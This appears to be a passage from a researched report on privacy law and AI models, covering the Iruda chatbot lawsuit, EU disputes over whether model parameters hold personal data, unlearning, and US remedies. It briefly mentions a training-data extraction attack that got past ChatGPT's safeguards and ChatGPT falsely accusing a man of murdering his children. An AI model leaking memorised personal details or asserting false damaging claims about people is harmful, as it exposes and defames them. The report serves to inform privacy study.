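These people had fewer ways to protect themselves than the app's users, who could close their accounts and demand deletion. A user's former boyfriend had no account to close, and would learn that Scatter Lab had his messages only if his ex told him. He would not have been fully protected even if the company had used only messages written by app users, because his ex might have written "I've sent the rent to your account" and included his bank account number. A company that trains a model to choose replies also needs both sides of the conversation, because the model learns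 from which message followed which.

It is harder to say whether the upload itself wronged him. People have always shown friends a lover's message and asked what it means, and few would call that a serious breach. Using Science of Love was similar, since the user wanted advice about a relationship that was also hers. If the law required consent from everyone in a conversation, people could hardly back up their own messages. Scatter Lab breached contextual integrity more clearly when it used the messages to build a public chatbot. He might have expected her to show his messages to a friend, but neither of them had any reason to expect this use.

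The published accounts don't make clear how the Commission saw this. Nearly all the violations that Jo and Future of Privacy Forum list concern the apps' users, some of them children. One, a failure to clearly inform "data subjects" and obtain their consent, could also cover correspondents, but neither account reports a separate finding about them.

Other people in this report were exposed in the same way. The preschool boys in LAION-5B did not post their own photograph, and many of the addresses in the Enron archive belonged to people who had only written to an Enron employee. People can limit what they publish about themselves, but they have little control over what friends, relatives and former partners hand over.

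### What the court awarded

Users began organizing a joint lawsuit within days of Iruda's suspension. The Korea Herald's *AI chatbot mired in legal dispute over data collection* (2021) reports that around 400 people sued. More than four years later, on June 12, 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ordered Scatter Lab to pay each plaintiff between 100,000 won (about $73) and 400,000 won (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

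Scatter Lab argued that it had pseudonymized the data sufficiently, and that training Iruda was scientific research, which would have exempted it from needing consent. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court rejected both arguments and found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. The summary doesn't mention any requirement that plaintiffs prove a stranger had read their messages, which few of them could have done.

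The highest award was four times the lowest, so the court must have distinguished between plaintiffs. Neither Lee nor Hogan Lovells explains the difference. The sensitivity of the plaintiffs' messages is a plausible reason, since Korean law gives extra protection to information about a person's sex life.

Even the lowest award was almost 600 times the regulator's penalty per user. If all 600,000 users had received it, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 billion won, or about $44 million. If 400 people each received the highest award, the company would owe 160 million won. These totals differ so much because the law didn't let a few users claim damages on behalf of everyone. *The National Assembly's National Policy Committee Must Include Compensation* (2025), a statement by the digital rights group Open Net Korea, objected that a bill then before parliament would raise the maximum fine for large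 breaches from 3% to 10% of a company's revenue but still leave damages out of collective actions over personal data.

Scatter Lab appealed in the summer of 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal. A later decision in a different case may help the company. On December 4, 2025, South Korea's Supreme Court rejected a claim by a website member whose data a hacker had stolen, ruling that anxiety alone, without actual damage, does not entitle a person to compensation (Asia Economy, *Personal Information Leaked in Hacking... Mere Anxiety Not Subject to Compensation*).

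According to the Supreme Court of Korea (2025), the hacker took data on 403,298 members, but only an email address and an encrypted password belonged to the plaintiff. The Iruda plaintiffs, by contrast, lost control of private conversations, and the company they had trusted with them decided to reuse them. Scatter Lab could still argue that a plaintiff who can't show that any of their sentences reached a stranger has suffered only anxiety. To answer that, the plaintiffs would probably have to persuade the appeal court that using someone's intimate messages without consent is itself a harm.

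## European law on whether a model contains personal data

Nobody disputed that Scatter Lab held personal data, because it stored sentences that people had typed. A model's parameters are only numbers, and European regulators disagree about whether they can also be personal data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". People can ask an organization what it holds about them, have mistakes corrected, and in some cases have the data erased or object to its use. The organization normally has a month to respond. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, which nobody can reasonably link to a person.

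Regulators agree that the GDPR covers personal data used in training and a chatbot's answers about an identifiable person. They disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. On either view, the Spanish engineer could ask Google to keep his number out of Gemini's answers. If Gemini memorized the number and the model's parameters count as his personal data, he could also ask Google to remove it from the model. If the model were openly published, he could make the same request to every company that runs a copy, and each would need a legal ground for keeping the number.

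### Fragments of words or stored text

In *Algorithms that Remember* (2018), Veale, Binns and Edwards argued that some models could legally be personal data, although companies have traditionally treated models as intellectual property. They drew on research into model inversion and membership inference, which suggested that an attacker may be able to work back from a model to its training data.

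The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection (2024), in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, concluded that language models store no personal data. A typical program splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into eight pieces, called tokens, including "Mü", "ller" and "ogen". The Commissioner argued that the model never stores the name, only numbers that make "ller" likely to follow "Mü" in some contexts. The EU's Court of Justice has found personal data in things like internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle numbers, but the Commissioner argued that a word fragment, unlike these, doesn't point to a particular person or their property.

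The Hamburg regulator also argued that the possibility of extraction attacks doesn't mean a model contains personal data. Under the EU Court of Justice's case law, a person is not identifiable if identifying them would be illegal or take a disproportionate effort. Attacks require expertise and usually a copy of the training data to check the results against, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

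The argument about tokens would apply equally to an ordinary letter, which a computer stores as numbers for single characters, none of which has anything to do with Mia Müller. Whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone can get the sentence back. The Hamburg regulator replies that a key can restore all of an encrypted text, while nothing can restore a model's whole training set. But a person is affected even if only their own details come out, and GPT-2 reproduced one person's full contact details. The Hamburg paper describes extraction as happening with fine-tuned models, but GPT-2 was not fine-tuned.

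The argument about effort is stronger, because researchers needed the training data to prove that a model had memorized something. But a stranger who wants to reach someone can call a leaked phone number without that proof.

German regulators disagree on whether a model contains personal data. The federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on AI models by stating that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

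### The test for an anonymous model

At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data still contains it. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such a model is not automatically anonymous and that regulators have to decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and information can relate to a person even when only software can read it.

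For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant. One is that somebody extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model. The other is that somebody obtains such data by querying it, whether on purpose or by accident. The EDPB gives no formula, but its condition amounts to

$$\max_{i}\,\max\big(p_{\text{direct}}(i),\; p_{\text{query}}(i)\big) < \delta$$

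where *i* runs over everyone in the training data and δ is the level at which a likelihood stops being insignificant. The maximum matters because the likelihood has to be insignificant "for any data subject". A model that exposes nobody on average can still fail because of one patient with an unusual X-ray. The EDPB puts no number on δ, so two regulators could look at the same measurements and disagree.

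Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from the model, taking into account the cost and time involved, the available technology, and other information an attacker might have. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger resistance to attack than a model that only a company's employees can use, though the company must also allow for outsiders gaining access by accident.

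A developer that claims its model is anonymous has to supply the evidence. It should document how it selected and filtered the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how the model performed in tests against known attacks. Passing those tests shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If a regulator can't confirm that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

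The EDPB and the Hamburg regulator also disagree about models trained unlawfully. In Hamburg's view, the developer's breach does not affect a company that later uses the model. The EDPB expects that company to check how the developer obtained the data, unless the model is anonymous.

The EDPB did not deal directly with the baseline guess. Its test is whether somebody can obtain data about a person in the training set, which is often possible from general patterns alone. The warfarin formula predicts genotypes almost as well for patients whose records were not used to build it, so it would be odd to say that it stores the genes of the patients whose records were. But the EDPB's opinion includes inaccurate, statistically inferred details among the personal data that a model can yield. A relative who uses the formula and writes "probably A/A" beside a patient's name has created personal data,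 whether or not the formula itself contains any.

### A staff face classifier and a chatbot

A firm's face classifier, trained on named photographs of its employees, would almost certainly fail the test. Its ordinary outputs are the names of people in its training data, so an attacker doesn't need inversion to obtain them. With access to the parameters, an attacker could also try to reconstruct the employees' faces, and the success rates in the experiments on face classifiers were far from insignificant.

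The firm could replace the names with staff numbers, but it would still have the list that connects them. If it discarded the labels and kept only the part of the network that turns faces into templates, it would be less clear whether the model contained personal data. Classifier inversion needs a target label, so the published success rates wouldn't apply, and the firm would have to run its own tests. Any templates it had stored for logins would still be personal data.

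GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, would also have failed the test for anonymity. Nasr and colleagues extracted real contact details from it with $200 worth of queries. The Hamburg regulator objects that this figure leaves out the researchers' time and skill and the text they collected to check the model's output. Even so, anyone who had heard of the repeated-word attack could have tried it.

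Current commercial chatbots are harder to judge because nobody outside the companies has published comparable counts. Most people's details are probably safe, since models seldom reveal details that occur once or twice in the training data. But the legal test covers everyone in the data, including a plumber whose number appears in dozens of directories. Uncertainty also counts against the developer, so a company can't claim its model is anonymous merely because no outsider has extracted anything from it.

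The French regulator, the CNIL, turned the EDPB's test into practical guidance in July 2025. It expects developers to check their models for memorized personal data, in particular by attacking them, and to document the results. It also considers that use of a system built on a model may fall outside the GDPR if robust filters keep users from obtaining personal data, even when the model on its own does not qualify as anonymous.

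That gives companies a way to use models that have memorized personal data, but it depends heavily on the filters, and the repeated-word attack got past ChatGPT's safeguards. Filters also don't protect a copy of the model that someone has stolen or downloaded. The EDPB similarly treats output controls as a way to reduce what queries reveal, not as protection against someone with direct access to the model.

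### Identifiable to whom

A hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key, and send the records to a company that trains a model on them. The hospital can identify the patients, but the company may not be able to. The Court of Justice addressed whether coded data are personal data for such a recipient in *EDPS v SRB*, a case between two EU bodies decided on September 4, 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of a failing Spanish bank to a competitor and asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It passed some of these comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a code in place of each author's name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments. The SRB replied that the comments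 were not personal data for Deloitte, because Deloitte could not trace the codes to their authors.

The Court held that a comment expressing somebody's opinion relates to that person, so it was personal data for the SRB. It also held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no reasonable means of identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB could identify them, and it had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position when it collected the comments. It therefore could not rely on Deloitte's inability to identify them.

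Under this ruling, the same model could be personal data for one company and not for another. A developer that holds the key to its training records, or can look a patient up, has a weaker case that the model is anonymous than a clinic that only uses the finished model. A patient might therefore have to send an erasure request to the developer, whose name the patient may not know. The ruling helps companies much less if a model has memorized names or phone numbers, because these identify people without a key. Publishing the model's parameters also raises the chance that some recipient can identify a patient.

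### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. Under the amendment, someone else's ability to identify a person would not by itself make information about that person personal data for an organization that couldn't identify them.

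The EDPB and the EDPS objected that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They also opposed letting the Commission decide alone when coded data stop being personal, because that would determine how far the GDPR extends. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the head of the EDPS warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

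Member states took the objections seriously. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) keeps the existing definition and adds an article on pseudonymization. The article would instruct the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymization effectively prevents anyone other than the original holder from identifying people in the data. That opinion would follow up on the SRB ruling but would not directly bind companies.

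The governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The position leaves the definition formally unchanged. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that it would also let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymizing it if they have a legitimate interest. This existing legal ground lets an organization use data without consent when it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's own interests don't outweigh that purpose.

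The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the governments can begin only after that. The Parliament's position is hard to predict because there are more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the package's privacy rules, which the campaign group noyb analyzed in its *Ranking*. As of December 2026, the definition of personal data in force since 2018 still applies.

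### Health, faces and public pages

The GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, genes, sex life and several other matters, even for a legitimate interest, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or medical care. The prohibition also covers biometric data used to identify a person, such as a template that a recognition system makes from a photograph for that purpose. An ordinary photograph isn't covered just because it shows a face.

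Health information can fall under this rule even without a name. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that the near-copied brain scan in their hypothetical case can be personal data if someone could reasonably link it to the patient, and that the developer must guard against memorization. They also criticize the law for treating very different risks alike, since a leaked scan that only the patient's own radiologist could recognize may fall into the same legal category as a line naming a patient. The EU's AI Act doesn't solve this problem because it sets no limits on how much a model may memorize.

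An exception covers sensitive data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. The EDPB stresses that public access alone doesn't meet this condition. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice asked whether the person had intended, by a clear action, to make the information available to the general public. The exception could not apply to the digital artist whose medical photographs turned up in LAION-5B, because she had refused permission to share them. It also could not apply to the unconscious child whose name and illness appeared in a CommonPool caption.

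Data protection law has no general exemption for personal data from public sources, even if the data aren't sensitive. Anyone who collects names and addresses from web pages needs a legal ground and must respect people's rights. If that ground is a legitimate interest, it matters whether people could expect the collection. When judging this, the EDPB tells regulators to consider the source, its privacy settings, and whether people know that their data are online. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined the face search company Clearview €30.5 million for building a database of faces from online photographs without a legal ground.

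The Meta ruling creates a bigger difficulty for developers of language models. The Court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item. A collection of billions of web pages is bound to contain someone's medical diagnosis. A strict reading of the ruling would therefore make most large training sets unlawful.

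A German appeal court in Cologne avoided that result in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on its users' public posts. It held that the prohibition covers sensitive details about other people in those posts only once the person concerned asks for their removal. This is practical for Meta but does little for people who don't know that a friend has posted about their illness. The Council's April draft took a middle course and would allow sensitive data in AI training only where they are incidental and residual, meaning that the developer didn't seek them out and some remain despite its safeguards.

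### False statements and the fine on OpenAI

Complaints about chatbots often concern false statements, which the GDPR covers because it requires personal data to be accurate. In April 2024, noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI declined to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that this would also block other information about them.

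A second complaint, in March 2025, was much more serious. ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man who asked about himself that he had murdered two of his children and gone to prison for 21 years. The answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town, which made the false claims more believable to anyone who knew him. noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and adjust the model. By then, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search and the chatbot no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

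These people would have a claim even under the Hamburg regulator's view. Its paper concludes that a person who enters their own name into a chatbot and gets incorrect information can demand correction or erasure of the output. They would only lack a claim to have the model's parameters changed.

Regulators have been slow to act on such claims, partly because the GDPR gives one regulator the lead when a company operates across the EU. That regulator is the one in the country of the company's main European office. OpenAI made an Irish subsidiary responsible for ChatGPT in Europe in early 2024, so the Austrian regulator passed the first noyb complaint to Ireland. The Irish regulator was still working on it in March 2025.

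The same rule decided the best-known European case. Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, when OpenAI had no office in the EU. It later fined the company €15 million after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not informed people properly, as ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. By the date of the decision, November 2, 2024, OpenAI had its Irish subsidiary.

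A court in Rome suspended Italy's fine against OpenAI in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The full reasoning, published that May, rests almost entirely on the procedural point that Italy had no jurisdiction over OpenAI, the trade news site PPC Land reports. The court therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's training was lawful or whether ChatGPT's model contains personal data.

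The Garante also fined the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025. PPC Land's description of the annulled penalty as the only GDPR fine on the launch of a generative AI product is therefore true only on a narrow reading.

### Erasing a person from a trained model

If a model does contain personal data, a person entitled to erasure needs the developer to undo part of the training. Ideally, the repaired model would be indistinguishable from one that never used the person's record. Researchers express this in much the same way as differential privacy. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the data, *x* the person's record and *U* the removal method. For every set *S* of possible models,

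$$\Pr[U(A(D), x) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon} \times \Pr[A(D \setminus x) \in S]$$

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε is close to 0, nobody can tell from the model that the record was ever there. Retraining from scratch without the record achieves this exactly, but no developer of a large model could afford to do so for every request.

A developer can prepare for erasure requests by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. To erase a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With 20 parts, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain everything, but the combined system is usually less accurate because each model learns from less data.

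This works badly for the people who need it most, because models mainly memorize details that occur many times. If a plumber's number is on 40 pages scattered at random over 20 parts of the training data, the expected share of parts containing the number is 1 − (19/20)⁴⁰, or about 87%. The developer would have to find all 40 pages and retrain roughly 17 of the 20 models.

Machine unlearning adjusts a model's existing parameters, which takes less computation than retraining. The Hamburg regulator doubts that a developer can change particular parameters without risking damage to the whole model. The adjustment may also only hide the data, as pruning did with memorized pictures in Stable Diffusion. Removing some people's records can expose others, as happened to about 11 patients in the hospital data that Jayaraman and Evans studied.

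Even perfect erasure may not stop the output that prompted the request. A model that never trained on the choir secretary's page could still work out her email address from her name and the choir's. ChatGPT's story that the Norwegian man had killed his children probably had no source to delete, since nobody had written that he did. In such cases, filtering the model's answers protects the person better than erasure. But if a published model's parameters contain someone's phone number, that person needs erasure, because anyone running a copy can switch the filter off.

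Regulators differ over how far difficulty excuses developers from complying with data protection law. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that a company can't invoke "technical impossibility" to justify breaking the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*. The CNIL was more lenient in its February 2025 guidance, accepting that cost or practical obstacles may sometimes justify refusing a data rights request about the model itself. It said it would consider what solutions were reasonably available and allow developers extra time. It also urged developers to make models anonymous wherever their purpose permits, which would spare them these requests.

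## American law: deletion orders, California's rules and the right to sue

Americans have far fewer rights than Europeans to make a company remove their details from a model, because the United States has no general federal privacy statute. Federal laws protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records and data that websites collect from young children. State laws fill some of the gaps. By June 2026, 22 states had general privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Solove's *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) explains that all of them exempt data that federal privacy laws already cover, and most exempt small businesses.

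House Republicans proposed a national privacy law in 2026, the SECURE Data Act. It would let people make companies delete their data and stop selling it, but it would override state laws on the same subjects, and nobody could sue under it. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) reported in September that experts did not expect Congress to pass any such law that year, and as of early December it had not.

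### Orders to destroy a model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal privacy enforcer, can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them. In several settlements it has made a company destroy its models as well as its data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Destroying the whole model avoids having to remove one person's record from it, and nobody has to prove that the model memorized anyone's data.

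The FTC first used algorithmic disgorgement in 2019, against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*. Three later settlements show what the remedy can do for the people whose data was used.

| Company | What the company had to delete | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos from deactivated accounts, face templates made without consent, models developed with users' photos | None |
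| WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | Data illegally collected from children, algorithms derived from it | $1.5 million penalty |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images from its face recognition system, algorithms developed from them | None |

According to the FTC, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, extracted millions of faces from users' pictures and used them to develop face recognition, which it also sold to businesses. The company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most users, who couldn't turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also kept the pictures of people who had left, after promising to delete them. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel quote a statement on the case that called the order a "course correction", because earlier settlements had let violators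 keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

Former Ever users finally got their photos deleted but received no compensation. The order also helped people who had never used the app and appeared only in a friend's pictures, since Everalbum had to delete the models built from those pictures. It protected their face templates less, because Everalbum had to delete a template only if the user who uploaded the photo had not consented. A wedding guest's template could therefore survive if the uploader had consented.

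Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight, collected data from more than 18,000 children under 13 without their parents' permission, according to MediaPost's *FTC Fines Weight Watchers $1.5 Million Over Children's Privacy*. The $1.5 million penalty comes to about $83 a child, but civil penalties go to the government, so the families gained only the deletion.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said the system produced thousands of false matches, and that employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. The agency's main complaint was that the company had failed to prevent harm from a bad system, rather than that it had obtained the pictures improperly. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes this kind of widening in the use of deletion orders, and notes that other enforcers and private litigants have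 taken up the remedy. The settlement did not compensate the customers Rite Aid had accused. It barred the company from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, and afterwards required it to tell people when it enrolled them in such a system and to answer their complaints in writing.

An FTC deletion order doesn't cover copies of the model that the company has already sold or published. A person can complain to the FTC but can't make it act, and the agency has lately become less willing to ask for deletion.

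Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that deletion was common in settlements under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025, including those with Amazon and General Motors. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard such measures as "more extreme", though he didn't rule them out. That day the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. According to the FTC, OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with their locations and other details. The settlement forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but orders no payment or deletion.

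The photos had gone to Clarifai, a face recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Clarifai deleted them anyway, along with the models trained on them, and certified this to the FTC in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. By then it had held the photos for over a decade. It did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody outside knows whether other companies hold models derived from them.

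### California's definition

California has gone furthest towards treating a model as personal data. In September 2024 it amended its Consumer Privacy Act through AB 1008, which took effect in January 2025. According to Francis, Do and Gray in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, the act now lists the forms personal information can take, including paper documents, video tapes, compressed files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". At least on paper, this settles for California whether a model can contain personal data, a question on which the Hamburg regulator and the European Data Protection Board disagree.

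The clause is awkward because it covers systems capable of outputting personal information, rather than models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed a version that instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning the parameters. A chatbot that looks up a woman's address on a website is capable of outputting it, even if its parameters hold nothing about her. If a chatbot has memorized her address but a reliable filter blocks it, the chatbot arguably isn't capable of outputting it, though anyone who stole the parameters might extract it. The enacted wording seems to cover the first chatbot more easily than the second. An industry association, CCIA (2024), called the clause "inaccurate and misleading" and correctly noted that the bill didn't define an AI system. Its broader objection is weaker, since researchers have repeatedly extracted personal details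 from models without web access.

The California act's right to deletion matters more to most people than this definition, but it covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. A developer that copied a man's phone number from his tennis club's website did not collect it from him, so he can't rely on that right even if the number is in the model.

The act also doesn't count publicly available information as personal information. This exemption covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person or widely distributed media lawfully made public. The version that named model weights would have denied the exemption to data that companies scrape from websites in bulk, but the legislature dropped that provision. So a plumber who advertises a phone number has no claim under the act when a chatbot repeats it. The GDPR, by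 contrast, has no general exemption for public data. A patient whose clinic's photographs leaked online is in a better position, because nobody lawfully made them public. The act also protects a face template that a company made without the person's knowledge, even from a public photograph.

### Deleting data at the brokers

California has a separate law for data brokers, which must register with the state every year. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send a single deletion request to all 500-plus registered brokers through a state website. Brokers had to start acting on the requests in August 2026 and must check for new ones at least every 45 days.

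An amendment passed in 2025 also makes each broker declare whether it has sold or shared people's data with a developer of generative AI in the past year. Each broker gives one yes or no for the whole company, so people can't tell whether their own records were included. A deletion request to the broker also doesn't cover data the developer already has. If a broker sold a record in spring and deleted it in August, a model trained on it in between may still hold it.

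The website helps more with live lookup, because a chatbot like Grok can't fetch a listing that the broker has deleted. But brokers may keep information from public records such as voter rolls and property deeds, which often include a home address. According to Representative Frank Pallone, a Democrat quoted by Roll Call, the SECURE Data Act would end even this protection by overriding the state law behind the website.

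### Health records

The federal health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 statute, bind health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and the firms that handle records for them. The rules do not cover symptoms that a person describes to a general chatbot.

The rules stop applying once a hospital has de-identified its records, which it can do in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, full-face photographs, all dates except the year, and exact ages above 89, as long as it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Or it can have an expert conclude that the risk of identification is very small, taking into account other information that recipients could reasonably get.

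The list does not fully protect the woman who broke a wrist, had a baby and started a rare drug. Removing the dates hides the months but can leave the three events in order, so anyone who knows the order may still find her record. The record meets the standard unless the hospital knows that someone could identify her from it. An expert who considered what she had posted online might reach a different conclusion. It is less clear whether the list covers X-rays. It includes "biometric identifiers", with fingerprints and voice prints as examples, and software can now match two X-rays of the same person, but hospitals still publish X-rays as de-identified.

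If a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes with the names left in, and the model reveals a patient's name and diagnosis to an outsider, the hospital has probably made an unlawful disclosure. The federal health department can investigate and fine it, but the patient can't sue under HIPAA, which only the government can enforce. If the hospital had properly de-identified the notes and the patient's former husband still recognized her in the model's output, the hospital would probably not have broken any HIPAA rule.

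Health apps mostly fall outside HIPAA, and in September 2026 the FTC withdrew a policy that required apps collecting health information to warn users of breaches, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*. A user whose diagnosis leaks from such an app may therefore be less likely to hear about it.

### Faces in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has protected face scans since 2008. Before a private company scans someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing why it wants the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a plaintiff doesn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself.

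From May 2018, Ever let only users in the European Union, Illinois, Texas and Washington choose whether to turn on face recognition. Those three states were the only ones that then had biometric privacy laws. Users also brought a class action under Illinois's biometric privacy law over the use of their photos to develop face recognition, and it was settled in February 2021, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data*. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a similar case over its photo-tagging feature, and the judge who approved the settlement that month expected each claimant to get at least $345.

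The statute covers face templates directly and requires companies to store them with reasonable care, so it fits the theft of a template database well. An employee whose firm trained a classifier on staff photographs has a less certain claim. The statute excludes photographs, so a court would have to decide whether training a network on them amounts to scanning the faces. When an image generator reproduces someone's portrait, the output is a photograph, so the statute does not apply unless the developer scanned the face earlier.

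Liability under the Illinois law depends on how the company obtained the scan, so a plaintiff needn't show that anyone could reconstruct a face from it. But an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job, and an employee who signs has no claim about the collection.

### When a person can sue

Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete harm. The leading case is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2021 by five votes to four. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked people's files with a warning that their names matched names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. The class action covered 8,185 people, and TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period at issue. The Court let those 1,853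 seek damages over the false warnings. It held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm, and compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer.

A memorized phone number that nobody has extracted looks a lot like the letter in the drawer. On this reasoning, its owner can't get damages in federal court just because someone might extract it. The owner could ask for an order to prevent the leak, but would have to show that the risk is imminent and substantial. The developer might reply that models seldom reproduce details that are rare in their training data. Someone whose details appeared there dozens of times would have a better argument.

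The Supreme Court left open whether worry about a known risk can be a concrete harm, and lower courts have since disagreed about similar claims after data breaches. In South Korea, Scatter Lab's users won damages in a trial court, and reports of the case do not mention that they had to prove a stranger had read their messages.

Standing is much easier to establish once a detail has reached somebody. The Supreme Court named disclosure of private information and intrusion on privacy as harms that courts have long recognized, and an American who got calls like the Spanish engineer's could probably rely on intrusion. A false accusation of murder would resemble the false TransUnion warnings, but only if someone other than the accused had seen it.

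The plaintiff still needs a law that the company has broken. California's privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches involving details such as a medical record or a name with a social security number. A phone number alone isn't enough. The older common-law claim for publicizing private facts applies only if the facts are private and publishing them is highly offensive, so it fits a diagnosis better than an address listed in the phone book.

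Claims about how a company collected data can avoid part of this difficulty. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that taking a worker's fingerprint without the consent Illinois requires was a concrete harm in itself. *TransUnion* has made such rulings easier to challenge, but it doesn't control who may sue in state courts, so Illinois residents can still bring these cases in their own state's courts.

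A person who suspects a leak also has trouble proving it. If a woman asks a chatbot for her own phone number and gets it, she has shown that the system can disclose the number, but not that it has disclosed it to anyone else. The company's logs might show whether it has, but she can usually demand them only after her case survives the company's motion to dismiss, and one ground for that motion will be that she hasn't shown concrete harm.

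## How the harms differ for a face, a diagnosis and a phone number

American judges who ask for concrete harm usually look for lost money, an injury, or personal information disclosed to someone else. In *Privacy Harms*, Citron and Solove (2022) argue that this test misses much of the harm that privacy violations cause. They list seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms.

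### What counts as harm

Most of the cases fit the list easily. ChatGPT's story that a Norwegian father had murdered his children threatened his reputation. The Spanish engineer's calls caused what Citron and Solove call disturbance, a psychological harm made up of interruptions and wasted time. An employer who rejects an applicant over a diagnosis causes economic and discrimination harm, because the applicant misses out on a job and the rejection adds to the stigma on everyone with that illness. If the applicant then stops confiding in doctors, that is a relationship harm.

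Autonomy harms are more disputed. They include breaking a promise about people's data, failing to tell them how a company uses it, and leaving them no control over it. If these count as harms, Scatter Lab harmed all 600,000 of its app users when it built the chatbot Iruda from their chats, including those whose sentences no stranger saw.

James Cooper and Joshua Wright think this goes too far. They imagine an oven app that improperly shares records of when its owner cooks. The owner didn't expect that but may be no worse off. Cooper and Wright would leave the problem to the market or the legal system. Citron and Solove reply that customers can't avoid a careless company if they don't know what it does. That is a good reason to punish the company, though it doesn't show that the oven's owner has lost much. Cooper and Wright's criticism is weaker for Iruda, since many people would go to a lot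 of trouble to keep strangers from reading their love letters, whatever the strangers did with them.

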